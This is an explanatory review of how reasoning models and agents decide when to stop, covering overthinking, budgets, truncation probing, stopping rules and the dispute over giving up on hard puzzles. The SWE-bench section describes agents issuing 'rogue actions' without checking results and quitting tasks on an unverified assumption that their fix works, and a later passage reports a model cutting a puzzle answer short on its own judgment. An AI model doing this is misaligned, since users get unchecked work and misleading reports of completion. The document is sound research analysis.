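# Overthinking, giving up and budget-aware stopping in reasoning models and agents

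## How models and agents come to stop

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line, reading the results and picking its next action. Both write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every token adds to the user's cost and waiting time.

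The amount of work a model does on a problem is not fixed in advance. A model may write 300 tokens on one problem and 30,000 on another, and it can stop too early or too late on either. Overthinking is continuing to reason after more reasoning has stopped improving the answer. Giving up is stopping without a solution although resources remain and more work had a fair chance of succeeding. Developers and researchers try to correct both failures with budgets, which are limits on tokens, tool calls or time. It is unclear whether a budget makes a model stop when further work is no longer worthwhile, or only cuts the work off or leads the model to stop near the limit.

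### How a reasoning trace ends

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model's vocabulary includes a special end-of-thinking token. If the software draws this token, the reasoning trace ends and the answer begins, so no separate component is needed to decide when to stop. At the end of each sentence, the method in *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares the end-of-thinking token with the most likely other token, and it closes the trace when the gap between them is small.

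The probability of the end-of-thinking token rises very steeply at the stopping point. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this rise in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, a study of pruning, which reduces the computation a model needs by setting a share of its weights to zero. They collected traces that an unpruned model had finished with a correct answer, fed them token by token into pruned versions of the same model, and recorded the probability of the end-of-thinking token at each position. With 10 percent of the weights removed, the lightest pruning they tried, the probability at the original stopping point rounds to 1.0000 on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). At positions more than 50 tokens earlier, the average log probability in the 7-billion-parameter model is −23.3, which corresponds to about one chance in 13 billion. The high probability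 at the end is not very surprising, because the original model stopped there. For most of a trace, the model is very unlikely to stop, though the average could hide a few earlier positions where it came close.

After heavier pruning, which removed 60 percent of its weights, the 7-billion-parameter model still gave the token a probability of 0.957 at the original stopping point. But 57 percent of the traces it wrote itself on the AIME problems failed to end within 16,384 tokens, against 20 percent for the unpruned model. On the harder problems of MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, 41 percent of the pruned model's unfinished traces already contained the right answer, which typically appeared about 2,100 tokens in.

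These traces had fallen into loops. Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned models the opening of a correct trace, up to a point just after the answer had appeared, and let them continue. In the unpruned model, a paragraph that repeated earlier text led to another repeating paragraph 3 percent of the time. At 60 percent pruning the figure was 33 percent. The researchers conclude that moderate pruning leaves the model able to recognize a stopping point and makes it less likely to reach one. (At 70 percent pruning recognition fails as well: the probability at the stopping point drops to 0.036.)

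They also computed the average difference in the model's internal activations between continuations that ended and continuations that looped, then added it to the activations while the model wrote. In 16 of 18 combinations of pruned model and benchmark, more traces ended. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 to 3.7 points, though the gains on single benchmarks were often within one standard deviation. This is decent evidence that how readily a model stops can change without changing what it can solve. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and had learned to reason by imitating example traces, so the figures may not carry over to large models that learned by reinforcement learning.

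### How an agent's run ends

An agent closes many traces in one run. The program around it, the harness, sends the conversation to the model, runs any tool calls it returns, appends the results and sends the longer conversation again. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, describes a short run in which the user asks for a security audit of some code. In the first turn, the model reasons and calls a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities. In the second, it reads the output and calls a text search. In the third, it writes its report and calls no tools. Each reply carries a label with the reason it ended, and the label on the report indicates to the harness that the model has finished its turn.

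Harnesses differ in what ends a run, as two designs in the documentation for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), show. In a code example from the older documentation, UK AISI's *agents api*, the loop ends as soon as a reply contains no tool call. The standard agent in UK AISI's *Agent Protocol* runs until the model calls a special submit tool, and if the model stops calling tools before then, the harness prompts it to continue. A count of how often agents give up therefore depends partly on the harness.

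The harness can also end the run. An example in UK AISI's *setting limits* allows ten minutes of working time per task, with a backstop of thirty minutes of elapsed time. Developers can limit the number of messages too.

A model stops naturally when it closes its reasoning, answers or submits, and is truncated when a limit ends the run first. Scores often don't distinguish the two, because a truncated trace has no final answer and so counts as a failure whatever it contains. Nguyen and colleagues extended their unfinished AIME traces from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens to find out what the lower limit had cut off. Of the unpruned 7-billion-parameter model's 24 unfinished traces, 20 now ended naturally, all with wrong answers. At 60 percent pruning, only 10 of 68 did, also all with wrong answers. The truncated traces had included both slow failures and endless loops.

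Natural stops can also be badly timed. In an example from *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), a model derived the right answer after 500 tokens, then wrote another 452 before ending its reasoning trace.

### Four controls that people confuse

"Budget" can refer to several different things, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

| Control | What reaches the model | Does it update during the run? | Can it end the run? |
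|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Nothing, unless someone also states the limit | No | Yes |
| Stated budget | A limit written into the input | No | Only with a hard cap behind it |
| Countdown | The amount that remains | Yes | Only with a hard cap behind it |
| Effort setting | A general level, such as low or high | Only if the developer changes it | No |

The simplest stated budget is a line in the prompt, such as "Use at most k tokens", an example from *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning. The survey also describes a hard cap with separate limits for the reasoning trace and the answer. When the trace reaches its limit, the software closes it and the model still has room to answer. Under a single cap on total output, the reasoning can use up all the tokens and leave none for the answer.

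Anthropic offers a hard cap, a countdown and an effort setting. The hard cap applies to each request and cuts off the reply when the model reaches it. The countdown, called a task budget, covers the whole run and is shown to the model but not the developer. Anthropic describes it as a "soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may overrun it to finish an action that would be worse to interrupt. The effort setting doesn't specify a number of tokens. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, a model at a low level makes fewer tool calls but still reasons about difficult problems, though less than it would at a higher level. OpenAI has a similar setting, with levels that range from none to max depending on the model.

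Stated budgets, countdowns and effort settings can affect how a model behaves, so it makes sense to ask whether the model uses that information well. The question doesn't apply to a hard cap the model isn't told about, because such a cap cannot affect its behavior before the cutoff.

### A rule for when to stop

Stopping is calibrated when the model stops at the point where the expected gain from further work falls below its cost, judged from the evidence so far. As a rule, the model should continue while

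(gain in the chance of success) × (value of success) > cost of the next step.

The classical form of the problem is Abraham Wald's sequential testing (1945), in which a statistician decides after each observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or make another observation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving a task is worth 100 units and that each step of work, say a thousand tokens, costs 2. A step then pays if it raises the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. Take three tasks:

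- **Easy.** The chance of a right answer is 60 percent at the start, 95 percent after one step and 96 percent from the second step on.
- **Hard.** The chance starts at zero and rises by 7 points a step until it reaches 70 percent after ten steps. Each later step adds 1 point.
- **Hopeless.** The chance is zero throughout, because a file that the task needs does not exist.

At first the model cannot distinguish the hard task from the hopeless one. If half of the tasks that look like this are hopeless, an early step has an expected gain of 3.5 points, which justifies taking it. After two steps, the model has enough information to determine which kind of task it has.

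The payoff is the chance of success times 100, minus 2 for every step. Under the rule, a model stops after one step on the easy task, because a second step would add 1 point for the higher chance of success and subtract 2. It works for ten steps on the hard task and quits after two on the hopeless one. The table compares this with a model that always works until it hits a fixed cap.

| Task | Rule stops after | Payoff under the rule | Payoff with a cap of 2 steps | Payoff with a cap of 10 steps |
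|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 step | 93 | 92 | 76 |
| Hard | 10 steps | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Hopeless | 2 steps | −4 | −4 | −20 |
| Total | 13 steps | 139 | 98 | 106 |

Ten steps is the best single cap for this mix of tasks, but it still earns about a quarter less than the rule. Even if the model stopped by itself on the easy task, a cap below ten would cut off the hard task, and a cap of ten or more would leave the model working on the hopeless one long after it had enough evidence to stop. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) derives the general result that when the value of another step varies from case to case, the best stopping point has to depend on the state the reasoning has reached rather than on a fixed depth.

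The two steps on the hopeless task gained nothing, but they were right given the information the model had. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) makes the same point about worthwhile work in general, and adds that two solvers who expect the same gain may value it differently. If success were worth 20 units instead of 100, a 7-point gain would be worth 1.4, less than the cost of the step, and it would be correct to drop the hard task immediately. Whether an early exit counts as giving up therefore depends on the value placed on success, which somebody has to set.

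The rule looks only one step ahead, which is sometimes not far enough. For example, reading a file doesn't fix a bug, but it may make the fix possible. *OS-Pruner* (2026) therefore compares the value of stopping now with the value of taking one more step and acting optimally afterwards, with a penalty for every token. It can then stop one unfinished trace and continue another whose current answer is equally good, if only the second has a promising line of reasoning left. A rule that stops at a fixed confidence level treats both traces the same way, and the paper shows that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large even with the best threshold.

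### Why accuracy cannot show that stopping is calibrated

In the example, the model that follows the rule succeeds on 55.0 percent of tasks on average and takes 13 steps. The model that always runs to the ten-step deadline is slightly more accurate, at 55.3 percent, but it takes 30 steps regardless of the evidence.

Counting tokens as well as measuring accuracy is of limited help. If a new stopping method matches the old accuracy with fewer tokens, the old traces were too long, but a lower token cap might have saved just as many. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) makes the related objection that the usual comparison with full-length reasoning ranks methods against each other but gives no reference point for how good stopping could be. More informative tests compare a method with a plain token cap at equal average length, or change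 the deadline and check whether the stopping point changes too.

Accuracy can fall with length on a plot even when longer reasoning does no harm, because the set of traces being counted changes. Among the AIME traces that the unpruned 7-billion-parameter model finished, 53.1 percent were right under the 16,384-token limit and 44.0 percent under the 65,536-token limit. No answer had changed, but the higher limit let more traces finish, and all of those were wrong. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found a similar effect in six reasoning models. Where accuracy fell as the token budget grew, it fell because of which traces were still running, and those traces on the whole kept or improved their answers.

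Zhou and colleagues argue that a stopping rule needs two probabilities, estimated at the same point in a trace: the chance that the model's answer is right if it stops now, and the chance that its eventual answer is right. The difference is the expected gain from letting the model finish, which the rule weighs against the number of tokens still needed. Many monitoring tools estimate only the second probability, so a forecast of 90 percent could describe a model that already has the answer or one that needs another five thousand tokens to find it.

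## Reasoning that continues past a correct answer

The first well-known report of overthinking is *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, which Xingyu Chen and colleagues published in December 2024, a few months after OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. They read complete responses from reasoning models and found redundant reasoning after a solution had appeared, particularly on simple problems. Reading full responses doesn't show how the extra text affected the model's chance of being right, so later researchers cut traces short and made the model answer from what it had written so far.

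### Cutting a trace after each step

The most thorough version of this method is step-wise truncation probing, which *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* introduced in 2026. The model writes a complete trace, which the researchers split at blank lines into steps of about 256 tokens. At each boundary, they cut the trace and have the model write 16 separate answers from the reasoning so far. Because all the cuts come from the same trace, a difference in accuracy between two cuts reflects the reasoning between them, apart from chance variation in the answers.

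Let L(k) be the number of reasoning tokens in the first k steps, P(k) the share of the 16 answers that are right after those steps, and n the number of steps in the whole trace. The reference point k* is the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. Two measures follow from it:

overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

accuracy lost = P(k*) − P(n)

Here is an invented trace of 1,000 tokens in four steps.

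| Steps kept | Tokens kept | Right answers out of 16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 25% |
| 1 | 250 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 500 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 750 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 12 | 75% |

Accuracy peaks after two steps and again after three, and the calculation uses the earlier cut. The overthinking ratio is 1 − 500/1,000, or 50 percent, and the accuracy loss is 12.5 percentage points.

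The researchers applied this to 92,448 traces from six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from AIME, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). In each cell below, the first number is the overthinking ratio in percent and the second is the accuracy lost in points.

| Model | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average |
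|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.4 / 3.0 | 45.4 / 1.7 | 35.4 / 16.2 | 49.1 / 9.9 | 41.1 / 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.4 / 2.5 | 89.3 / 1.2 | 71.6 / 14.2 | 57.6 / 18.3 | 70.5 / 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 / 1.5 | 92.0 / 1.7 | 73.9 / 10.7 | 68.2 / 8.6 | 74.4 / 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 62.9 / 9.8 | 82.4 / 2.8 | 58.8 / 25.6 | 62.8 / 15.4 | 66.7 / 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 59.0 / 7.5 | 79.3 / 1.8 | 65.2 / 18.7 | 55.9 / 10.0 | 64.8 / 9.5 |
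| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 59.9 / 5.0 | 84.6 / 1.8 | 63.6 / 16.4 | 66.2 / 12.4 | 68.6 / 8.9 |
| Average | 57.2 / 4.9 | 78.8 / 1.8 | 61.4 / 17.0 | 59.9 / 12.4 | 64.3 / 9.0 |

On average, the models wrote almost two thirds of their reasoning after the point where accuracy was highest. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, however, the overthinking ratio has a weak negative correlation with the loss in accuracy. MATH-500, for example, has the highest ratio and the smallest loss. Most late steps don't change accuracy. Among those that do, decreases become more common relative to increases, and in some stretches they outnumber them.

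The accuracy lost can never be negative, because k* is defined as the cut with the highest accuracy, and the end of the trace is one of the cuts. It is also inflated, because the accuracy at k* is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a trace has 32 steps and the model's true chance of answering correctly is 50 percent at all 33 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy will be about 75 percent on average, so the measured loss will be about 25 points even though the trace lost nothing. The inflation is smaller when the model is nearly always right, which may partly explain why the loss is so small on MATH-500, where these models score about 95 percent.

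The researchers repeated the calculation with fewer answers per cut. The average loss was 11.1 points with 4 answers, 9.9 with 8, 9.3 with 12 and 9.0 with all 16. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and these four values follow that pattern closely. Extending the pattern to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points. This rough extrapolation suggests that most of the measured loss is not due to sampling noise.

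### Wasted and harmful reasoning

A model that loses several points on average might have become slightly less reliable on many questions, or it might reach the right answer on some questions and then replace it with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, counted cases of the second kind. They split each trace into steps at line breaks, cut it off after each step, and inserted a sentence written as if the model had suddenly found the answer, so that it had to state one. Any reasoning after the first cut that gave the right answer is wasted if the final answer is still right (they call this "verbose") and harmful if the final answer is wrong.

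Their results for two language models on text-only questions are below, as percentages of all questions.

| Model and benchmark | Right at the end | Right at some cut | Right at some cut, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

The last column is the rate of harmful overthinking. The first column is an upper limit on how often the extra reasoning was wasted but harmless, because models that ended with the right answer had usually, but not always, reached it before the last step. The models ended with the right answer in 54 to 76 percent of the cases where they reached it at any point. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its figures are coarse.

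The study's main experiments used five models that reason about images as well as text. Their average rate of harmful overthinking was lower, at 10.1 percent. The amount of wasted reasoning varied widely between models. DualMind-VLM, trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning, wrote about 5 steps after its first correct answer, while R1-VL wrote 15 or more.

Caldarella and colleagues also had another language model read 4,842 harmful traces and classify what went wrong between the last right answer and the end. Models misread the picture or drew a conclusion that didn't follow more often than they made arithmetic errors, which were never the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. In one trace, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then decided that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its total to five. In another, a model was asked which population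 would fall if gulls disappeared. It correctly answered krill, but later switched to herring, although by its own explanation the herring would increase.

Roughly 100 steps after a model first reached the right answer, the chance that it still had that answer had fallen to about 20 percent. This figure overstates the problem, because most traces end long before that, and those that continue for another hundred steps probably come from questions the model was struggling with anyway.

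### Whether the model should have stopped

Researchers find a model's first right answer by checking its answer at each point where they cut off its reasoning against the answer key. The model doesn't have that key, so these results don't show that it should have stopped there.

One problem is that repeated checking rewards guessing. A solver that knows nothing and picks one of four options at random at each of ten cuts would hit the right option at least once on 94 percent of questions and have it at the end on 25 percent. By the definition above, the other 69 percent would count as harmful overthinking. Stopping at the first right answer would almost quadruple the solver's score, even though it never had a reason to stop there.

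Some evidence suggests that lucky guesses aren't the main reason models abandon right answers. Caldarella and colleagues found harmful overthinking in 24 percent of solved cases when the question was open-ended and in 11 percent when it was multiple-choice. Lucky guesses should produce the opposite pattern, because an open-ended answer is much harder to hit by chance. The comparison is imperfect, since open-ended questions may also be harder. But the model abandoned a right answer on a third of the AIME problems, and blind guessing could not produce that rate when each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

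A correct answer may still need checking even if it isn't a guess. In a hypothetical example, a model spends 1,000 tokens on each of ten problems and drafts six right answers. It then spends another 1,000 tokens checking each draft. It corrects three of the four wrong answers but changes one of the six right answers to a wrong one, so it finishes with eight right.

In hindsight, overthinking did harm on one problem, and the second half of the trace was wasted on five others. Stopping at the first right answer would have given nine right answers with fewer tokens, but always stopping after the draft would have given six. With the information available, checking every draft was better than checking none, and the model could have reached nine only if something in the traces distinguished the right drafts from the wrong ones.

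Measurements of overthinking give an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve. How close a model can get to that limit depends on whether it, or a program monitoring it, can recognize a correct answer without the answer key.

### How much better stopping could gain

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* calculates this upper limit for three kinds of stopping rule. In each case an oracle, which can see the accuracy at every cut, chooses where to stop so as to get the most right answers from a given total of tokens. The difference lies in what the oracle may choose:

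- With routing, it chooses between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question.
- With a fixed budget, it sets a token cap for each question, and the cap applies to all 16 traces the model wrote on that question.
- With early exit, it chooses a separate stopping point for each trace.

Full reasoning scores 72.3 percent on the same measure.

| Oracle | Share of tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
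|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Fixed budget | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Early exit | 14.2% | about 81% |

The order of the rows was certain in advance, because a cap can reproduce any routing choice and separate stops can reproduce any cap. A cap chosen for each question, even by an oracle, captures less than half of the possible gain in accuracy. One reason is that when a model answers the same question twice, the overthinking ratios of the two traces differ by 20 percentage points on average. A cap set before the model starts cannot adjust for this difference.

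However, both the 14.2 percent and the 81 percent make early exit look better than it is. The early-exit oracle has the most cuts to choose from, so it benefits most from lucky ones. It also saves tokens by using none on questions the model never gets right, which it can identify from the start. This saving has little to do with overthinking.

The researchers then tested one published method of each kind on the same traces. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question whether long reasoning will help, Predictive Scheduling predicts how many tokens a question needs, and ThinkBrake monitors the end-of-thinking token. All three fell short of the oracle for their own kind of rule, but the paper only plots the margins and doesn't give numbers. The comparison slightly favors the methods because it doesn't count the compute used to produce their signals.

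### Rules that stop without the answer key

A simple rule is to stop when the answer no longer changes. Caldarella and colleagues tested this on their image models by extracting an answer after every step and ending the trace once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of consecutive steps. Waiting for five identical answers cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 percent. Waiting for two cut the trace to 5.1 steps and accuracy to 63.2 percent. The rule made traces much shorter but achieved none of the accuracy gain seen with the oracle. An answer that stays the same may be a mistake that later reasoning would have corrected.

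They also report that the rule increased harmful overthinking from 10.1 percent to 18.4 percent with five identical answers and to 14.1 percent with two. These figures are hard to reconcile with their definition of harmful overthinking, under which accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of questions on which a correct answer ever appeared. A shorter trace has fewer places for a correct answer to appear, so the sum should not rise, yet it goes from 76.6 percent for full traces to 82.7 percent with the five-answer rule. The reported loss of accuracy is safer to rely on than the reported increase in harmful overthinking.

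Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, looked for a signal in what the model is doing. They first located the earliest right answer in traces that ended correctly, and found it within the first third of the steps on average. They then labeled every step with one of 13 types, such as recalling a definition or verifying a result. Before the first right answer, models often restated the problem and recalled definitions, which the researchers call constructive steps. Afterwards, verification and final conclusions became much more common, and these they call evaluative steps. The stopping rule follows the balance between the two:

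R = constructive steps so far / (constructive steps so far + evaluative steps so far)

With six steps of each type, R is 0.5. A small classifier labels each step as the model finishes it. If R stays at or below a chosen threshold for five steps in a row, the program ends the reasoning and gives the model 100 tokens to state its answer. A higher threshold stops the model sooner. The rule doesn't use the answer or need access to the model's internal probabilities.

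*TRACES* claims to cut token use by 20 to 50 percent with accuracy comparable to full reasoning. This holds on some benchmarks but not others. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B used 35 percent fewer tokens and scored 65.2 percent, the same as with full reasoning. On MATH-500, the same model's score fell from 92.3 to 86.5 percent with 22 percent fewer tokens, and to 73.5 percent with 49 percent fewer. On 60 AIME problems, its score fell from 48.3 to 41.7 percent with 20 percent fewer tokens.

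*TRACES* also compares poorly with a much simpler method. Belkhiter and colleagues prompted the same models to avoid verbosity and excessive verification. The table pairs this prompt with the *TRACES* threshold that has the closest token saving, except in the last row, where the threshold shown saves less than the prompt.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy at full length | *TRACES*: tokens saved, accuracy | Request in the prompt: tokens saved, accuracy |
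|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, MATH-500 | 92.3% | 21.6%, 86.5% | 20.6%, 93.3% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 95.4% | 33.9%, 87.8% | 35.0%, 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, GSM8K | 91.0% | 20.0%, 89.1% | 23.8%, 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, GPQA | 60.3% | 34.9%, 60.3% | 31.7%, 57.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BeyondAIME | 42.0% | 20.0%, 34.0% | 29.5%, 45.0% |

*TRACES* does better on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, and on GPQA. The request saves about as many tokens or more on the two MATH-500 rows and on BeyondAIME, a harder competition set, without lowering accuracy. A request changes how the model reasons from the first token, so the model can write a shorter but complete argument, whereas *TRACES* cuts off a full-length argument partway through.

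The researchers' count of evaluative steps probably explains the pattern of losses. On the easiest MATH-500 training problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B or a similar model solved, there were on average 0.25 evaluative steps before the first right answer and 10.3 after it. On the hardest problems they solved, there were 4.4 before it. On the hardest problems they got wrong, the models averaged about 23 evaluative steps. On a difficult problem, a model checks partial results and wrong candidates as well as right answers. The rule responds to all this checking, so it sometimes stops a model that is discovering an error.

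Lower thresholds avoid some of this but save fewer tokens. The threshold still has to suit the difficulty of the problems, so choosing it requires the same sort of knowledge as choosing a good token cap. The percentage of time saved is also smaller than the percentage of tokens saved. With the classifier running alongside it, the 14-billion-parameter model took 151 seconds to write a response that otherwise took 129. At that rate, 22 percent fewer tokens would shorten the wait by about 8 percent.

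All of these rules fall well short of the oracle. They show that some unnecessary reasoning can be detected on easier questions, where the first answer is usually right and an observer would lose little by assuming so. Unlike these rules, training a model to stop earlier changes the traces as well as the stopping point.

### Overthinking as a preference for reasoning over acting

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines overthinking differently for agents, as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. The agents in the study worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, where they could read files, edit code and run tests. They could therefore run a test instead of imagining what it would show.

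The researchers identified three patterns of behavior:

- In analysis paralysis, the agent writes longer and longer plans and carries out little of them.
- In rogue actions, it issues several dependent actions at once after an error, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- In premature disengagement, it ends the task because it predicts that its fix works, or that nothing will, and doesn't check.

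Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run from 0 to 10, using the run's full record and a description of these patterns. A score up to 3 indicates that the agent interacted with its environment appropriately, and 8 or more that it had disengaged from it. The model wasn't told whether the agent had fixed the issue. Four human experts scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's, though 20 is a small sample of the roughly 4,000 runs in the dataset.

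Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Models with higher scores resolved fewer issues, but this comparison can't establish that overthinking caused the failures, because a weak model may fail first and turn to planning afterwards. A test within a single model, o1, is more convincing. One run at low reasoning effort resolved 21.0 percent of the issues. Running it twice and keeping the run with the lower score raised this to 27.3 percent, so the score gives some information about which attempt succeeded. The reported cost was $800, against $1,400 for one high-effort run that resolved 29.1 percent. But $800 is exactly twice the price of a low-effort run and appears to leave out the cost of scoring the runs.

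Surprisingly, o1 overthought more at low effort, the setting that produces fewer reasoning tokens, than at high effort. Cuadron and colleagues write that its overthinking score was 35 percent higher at low effort, but the averages in their table are 2.77 and 2.43, a difference of 14 percent, with a spread of about 3 points around each. They describe the difference as statistically significant. It is modest by either figure, and its direction matters more than its size.

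This doesn't contradict the experiments on mathematics, because they measured something different. Truncation probing counts the tokens a model writes after its answer has stopped improving. The agent score rates whether a model acts on evidence or on assumptions, and it ignores length. It couldn't have included the length of o1's reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't reveal the reasoning tokens and the judge was given only the agent's actions and visible text.

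Also, unlike a mathematics problem, a software issue doesn't contain everything the model needs. An agent can't learn what is in an unopened file by reasoning more, but more reasoning may lead it to open the file, and less reasoning can make that less likely. An agent that edits one line, assumes it works and ends the run without testing it uses very few tokens but would still score high for premature disengagement. If the edit was wrong and a test would have exposed it, the agent's mistake was stopping too early.

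## Giving up on hard puzzles

A model can also stop too early on a problem that needs no outside information. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June, reported that reasoning models write shorter traces once puzzles become too hard for them, leaving much of their token allowance unused. Critics replied the same month that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the answers to others were too long to write out.

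When a model produces a short trace on a hard puzzle, it may have given up on a puzzle it could have solved, or it may have stopped at a point where more tokens would not have helped.

### Shorter traces on harder puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces while the rules stayed the same.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
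| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs, growing roughly in line with N |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of N blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in line with N |

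The models had to write out every move, and a simulator marked the answer wrong if any move was illegal. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort levels. They allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens and analyzed 25 responses per model at each puzzle size.

Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some puzzle size. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2 percent of the 8-disk puzzles and almost none with 9. On River Crossing, the models mostly failed with three or more pairs.

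The number of reasoning tokens rose with puzzle size until accuracy was close to collapse, then fell. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper shows the drop only in charts, without giving numbers.

The researchers also extracted the candidate solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote within its traces. On small puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones, which is overthinking. On medium-sized puzzles, it found correct solutions late. On Tower of Hanoi with 8 or more disks, almost no candidate was correct at any point, so there is little reason to expect a somewhat longer trace to have succeeded.

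In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a complete solution procedure into the prompts for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Apparently they had trouble both finding a long procedure and carrying it out.

### Whether the answers fit

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argues that the apparent collapse reflects limits on output length. Tower of Hanoi with N disks requires 2^N − 1 moves, and Lawsen counts about 10 tokens per move. The prompt asked for complete move lists in both the reasoning and the answer, so the last column below allows for two copies.

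| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

A 10-disk answer fits easily within the 64,000-token limit. A 12-disk answer fits only if the model writes the list of moves once, and a 15-disk answer would need five times the limit. Lawsen's objection is right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. But the objection doesn't explain the failures at 8 disks, where two complete lists would use 8 percent of the limit.

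An earlier version of Lawsen's reply seemed to explain the collapse. It assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would make 6 or 7 disks the largest feasible puzzle. Lawsen corrected the calculation after commenters pointed out that models don't do this. In the current version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and argues that the models choose to stop because they misjudge how much room they have. In a replication that Lawsen cites, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

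This probably accounts for some of the short answers. However, a model that knew the full list of moves and only cut it short would make no illegal moves before stopping. In the responses that Shojaee and colleagues analyzed, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for 8 disks, and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for 10.

A small error rate is enough to produce a steep collapse. If a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time, it will write a flawless list for 7 disks 28 percent of the time, for 8 disks 8 percent of the time, and for 10 disks almost never. Its effort could be the same in all three cases. (Real errors are less regular than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with 10.)

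Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give firm numbers. The models clearly know the procedure, but many programming courses teach this program, and writing it is a different task from carrying out thousands of moves without a mistake.

The objection about River Crossing is that puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution with the three-person boat that Shojaee and colleagues used for every puzzle with more than three pairs. They counted every response to these unsolvable puzzles as a failure, although a model that recognizes an impossible puzzle is right to stop. They have since dropped these puzzles too, and point out that the models were already failing at three pairs.

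### Which findings have held up

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks, in ten trials at each size.

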